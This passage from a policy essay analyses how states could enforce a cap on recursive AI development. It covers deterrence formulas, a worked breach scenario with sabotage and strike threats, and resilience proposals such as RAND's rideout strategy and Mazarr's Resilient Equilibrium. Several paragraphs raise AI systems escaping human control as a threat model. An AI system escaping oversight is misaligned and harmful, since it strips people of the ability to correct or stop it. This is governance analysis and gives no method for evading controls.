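The law is less settled for cyberattacks that fall short of force. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off that divides governments. Treating respect for sovereignty as a binding rule protects a government from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own hacking abroad. A government that wants to keep the option of enforcing a cap through covert sabotage has a reason to oppose such a rule, but without it, the government's own AI projects have less legal protection.

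None of this would physically stop a determined enforcer, but it can lose bases, allies and trade if it launches an attack that most countries consider illegal. A breacher can count on that when judging whether the threat is real.

### Why a threat needs a promise

As with sanctions, a threat of attack deters only if complying brings safety. Let r be the chance that a state suffers the threatened attack even if it keeps the cap. The total chance of an attack on a breacher then has to exceed

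(G + rC) / (G + C)

where G and C are the gain and loss from the two-step game. With both at 100, the threshold is 50% if compliance is perfectly safe, 65% if r is 30%, and 80% if r is 60%. If an attack is certain either way, no threat can deter the breach.

This matters most when the enforcer would profit from attacking. Destroying a rival's data centers puts the attacker ahead in AI, whether or not the rival broke a cap. In the earlier false-alarm example, a response cost 120 and averted a harm of 200 if the breach was real, so the enforcer needed to be 60% sure. If the attack also gives the enforcer a lead worth 60, it needs to be only 30% sure. If the lead is worth more than 120, the enforcer will attack even a rival it knows to be innocent.

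When an enforcer wants to get ahead, its rival can easily believe its threats but has little reason to believe its promises. Jacob Stokes's suggestion that Washington consider strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first has this problem, because it includes no limit that the United States would also observe. It might also give Beijing a reason to race in secret, since holding back would keep China safe only if it accepted second place permanently.

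Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't trust one another's assurances about superintelligence, and that Russia, for example, would not be comforted by an American promise to use it peacefully. That is a good reason to back assurances with actions. The enforcer could freeze its own advanced projects before an attack and let inspectors confirm the freeze. If the freeze cut the value of its lead to 20, the enforcer would need to be 50% sure of a breach before attacking. The MIRI draft has an advantage here over a tacit cap, because an attacker would still be subject to the same limits and monitoring as its target.

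MIRI also suggests combining threats with credible promises to share AI's benefits, but Barnett and Scher list how to make such promises believable as an open research question. The enforcer could start by sharing permitted AI, which it could withdraw after a breach.

Some people think a treaty could rely mostly on assurance. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty. This matches the case in the RAND model described earlier where a country doesn't benefit from racing alone, and each country mainly needs to know that the other is holding back. The argument fails if one government takes the danger much less seriously than the other, and a treaty can't assume that its members will always agree on how serious the danger is.

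### One breach from suspicion to repair

To see how these devices fit together, suppose two rivals have agreed to a cap on recursion. Ninety percent of each country's chips need regular licenses from both governments. One country secretly uses a quarter of its chips to start a recursion that would take 26 weeks. The other has announced how it will respond.

| Week | What the enforcer does | How the breacher can stop | Why the enforcer might hesitate |
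|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Privately asks about a site that uses full power but serves few customers | Blames an overeager company and closes the project | The question may expose a spy |
| 5 | Requests an inspection | Shuts the project down and admits inspectors | Allies think the evidence is thin |
| 8 | Lets the breacher's chip licenses expire after it refuses | Admits inspectors in return for new licenses | The breacher will stop renewing the enforcer's licenses too |
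| 12 | Sabotages the project and privately admits it | Gives in without public humiliation | It has to use up a secret cyberweapon |
| 16 | Threatens to strike the site's power supply in week 20 | Accepts a public deal, perhaps through a mediator | The strike could start a war |
| 18 | Calls off the strike after the breacher gives in, and restores licenses in stages | Keeps cooperating to get all its chips back | Keeping the penalties would preserve its lead |

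The expiring licenses slow the project the most. They leave the breacher with a tenth of its chips, and even if the project gets all of them, it runs at 40% of its former pace. The 18 weeks of work that remained in week 8 would take 45 weeks, so the project would finish in week 53 instead of week 26. If the sabotage delays it by another four weeks, it would finish in week 57.

The extra time is useful but makes delay tempting. In week 16, officials who oppose a strike can point out that the project is still 41 weeks from finishing. They can make almost the same argument in week 20. If the breacher expects this, it may ignore the deadline. The enforcer is also under pressure to end the dispute quickly, because its own chips have been off since the breacher stopped renewing their licenses.

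The breaching government can back down most easily early on, before anyone outside the two governments knows about the breach, which is a good reason to keep the first question private. By week 16 its leaders may feel that they can't retreat in public, so a mediator or a face-saving statement could help more than another threat.

Restoring compliance takes longer than ending the recursion. If inspectors need 12 weeks to confirm the shutdown, the enforcer could return some licenses each month, as long as the inspections go well. If the enforcer demanded new concessions after the breacher had given in, everyone would learn that giving in doesn't bring relief from penalties.

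The breacher also keeps what it has learned. By week 18 it has done the equivalent of 10.4 weeks of work at full speed, or 40% of the recursion. If its researchers can reuse all of that work, a second attempt would take under 16 weeks. The repaired cap would therefore need an earlier red line or closer monitoring than the original.

### Resilience instead of threats

Two RAND proposals aim to make attacks on AI projects less rewarding, rather than to make the threat of attack more believable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. A country whose nuclear forces could ride out an attack and still strike back didn't have to fire at the first warning.

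Their strategy is to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. They want Washington to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

In the war-risk formula, protecting AI projects lowers the share of harm that an attack averts, and being able to cope with a rival's breakthrough lowers the harm itself. If two rival countries took both steps, and the share fell from 80% to 30% and the harm from 100 to 60, the highest chance of war that either would accept to stop the other's project would fall from 7.5% to 1.3%.

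Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Most importantly, it would protect society as a whole by improving cybersecurity, disaster recovery and infrastructure defenses, and by dispersing and hardening data centers.

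Mazarr argues that MAIM contradicts the lesson of the Cold War, when peace was more stable because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike. Under MAIM, both sides would be constantly ready to strike first. He also expects many of the serious dangers to arrive separately, as engineered pathogens, cyberattacks or AI systems that escape control. He thinks great powers would cause few of the deliberate ones, and bombing another country's data centers would do little about an attack by terrorists.

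Mazarr concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A bigger problem for anyone who fears the technology itself is that neither proposal tries to stop a state from building superintelligence. If nobody can control it, sturdier data centers might only help the project survive. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defenses can always keep up. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be able to use powerful AI to cause great harm before the defenses are ready.

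### Vulnerable or protected projects

MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, because a state that can't damage a project can't credibly threaten it. Resilience makes projects harder to damage, which removes the temptation to strike but also a way to enforce the cap. In the false-alarm example, monitoring flagged 40 real breaches and 95 innocent projects. Protection that made attacks useless would prevent the 95 mistaken attacks, but also the 40 justified ones.

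Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. Mazarr and his colleagues fear that MAIM would make each side nearly paranoid about the other and ready to attack at the first bad sign. Both fears are reasonable, and the choice between protecting projects and leaving them vulnerable depends partly on which danger seems greater. A government that mainly fears war should prefer resilience, while one that thinks superintelligence would probably escape human control has a stronger reason to leave projects vulnerable, including its own.

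Governments can combine some parts of the two approaches. They can protect hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems from AI-enabled attacks without making a recursion harder to stop. They could also guard their most advanced models against theft while keeping the data centers open to inspectors and subject to joint off-switches. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack could be made conditional on inspectors continuing to confirm that a project is staying under the cap. That would provide the assurance that MAIM lacks, but it would give up the unconditional safety that Mazarr wants.

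States can't disperse and fortify their AI projects and also rely on sabotage or missiles to enforce a cap. The order in which they act also matters, because a state with a few large, exposed data centers can still protect them later, but one that has scattered its chips across hundreds of hidden sites would find it hard to prove to a rival that it had brought them all back.
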